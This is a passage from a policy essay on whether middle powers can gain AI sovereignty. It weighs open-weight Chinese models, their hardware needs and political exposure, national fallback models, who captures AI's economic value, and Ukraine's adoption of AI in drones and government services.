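An open-weight model protects a country only if the country has the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 18 of them. Many ministries could afford that, but serving a whole economy would take far more. Leicht also lists the shift to inference scaling, in which models use more compute per answer, among the risks of relying on open models. The hardware usually belongs to someone else, too. According to Chatham House, most countries depend almost entirely on American providers for cloud computing.

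The best open models are also Chinese, so a country that adopts them to avoid depending on the United States depends partly on China. It can keep the models it has, but Chinese companies decide whether to release newer ones and on what terms. Moonshot, for example, released K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*. The Chinese government may be happy to keep the country's models available, since wide use brings influence. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping promised cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through China's new AI organisation.

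Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open models used as insurance are both more capable and "more politically exposed" than people commonly assume. A government might come under American pressure to stop using Chinese models, or decide they are unsafe for sensitive work. An American open model would avoid some of this, but Raschka puts the best one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further than K3.1 Pro.

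These concerns matter more in some places than in others. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) describes African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. A small company in Nairobi may have more control with a Chinese model it can afford and adapt than with an American one it has to rent.

Several writers want middle powers to have their own alternative. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* argues for national models as an "always-on fallback", with American frontier models still the first choice. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that a coalition build a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier. Either would cost far less than trying to lead, and would raise *A*, the value of the alternative that nobody can withdraw, even if most users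 never switched to it. Switzerland has already trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code, though the model is far behind the frontier.

### Does the money come from building AI or using it?

If most of the benefit of AI goes to its users, being unable to build a frontier model matters less. Silicon Continent expects competition between developers to stay intense, so that profits go to hardware suppliers and to the companies that use the models. Forethought, a research group, argues that the producers of general-purpose technologies often capture little of their value. It adds that most of what AI needs to be useful, such as workers and factories, is outside the United States, so most of the economic gains should be too. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra goes further in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026).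 She rejects the idea that frontier models are at the core of all value, and regards closer integration with American laboratories as a trap for European industry.

This view has some historical support. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and most of the rest went to consumers. But this is an average over many technologies that competitors could eventually copy. In Chokepoint World, nobody could copy the best models, so developers could charge much more or use the models to compete with their own customers.

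Ukraine is probably the best example of a country that has gained from using AI without building frontier models. Späth reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies work on AI-powered drones. Some of these drones can lock on to a target and keep following it when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In April 2026 the army captured an enemy position using only unmanned machines. Ukraine developed these systems because it was at war and could test them constantly, and few countries would want to be in that position.

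The software on such a drone runs on board, so no foreign company can switch it off in flight. Ukraine's intelligence work depends more on foreign companies, because it also uses software from the American company Palantir to combine satellite images, drone footage and social media posts. Even a country that uses AI very well may therefore need an American supplier for some of its most important tasks.

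Ukraine has also done well in civilian government. The country claims, in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), to have risen from 102nd to fifth in the world in digital government services in about six years. This is good evidence that a middle-income state can adopt new technology quickly, but weaker evidence about AI, because the ranking covers online services in general and the rise began before ChatGPT was released.

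Some uses hardly need a frontier model. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a mobile signal. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are enough for the great majority of uses, including manufacturing, health care and shipping, but not for some military uses.

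But adoption can increase dependence. Forethought suggests that the more middle powers use frontier AI, the more its developers would lose by cutting them off. This is true, but the users would lose more too, and a hospital would suffer sooner than Anthropic. In the formula above, heavy use of one model raises *S*, the cost of switching. Governments can keep *S* down by requiring important systems to work with at least two models, one of them on machines they control. Running the same work on both would also let them measure the premium for the tasks they care about, which no general index can do.
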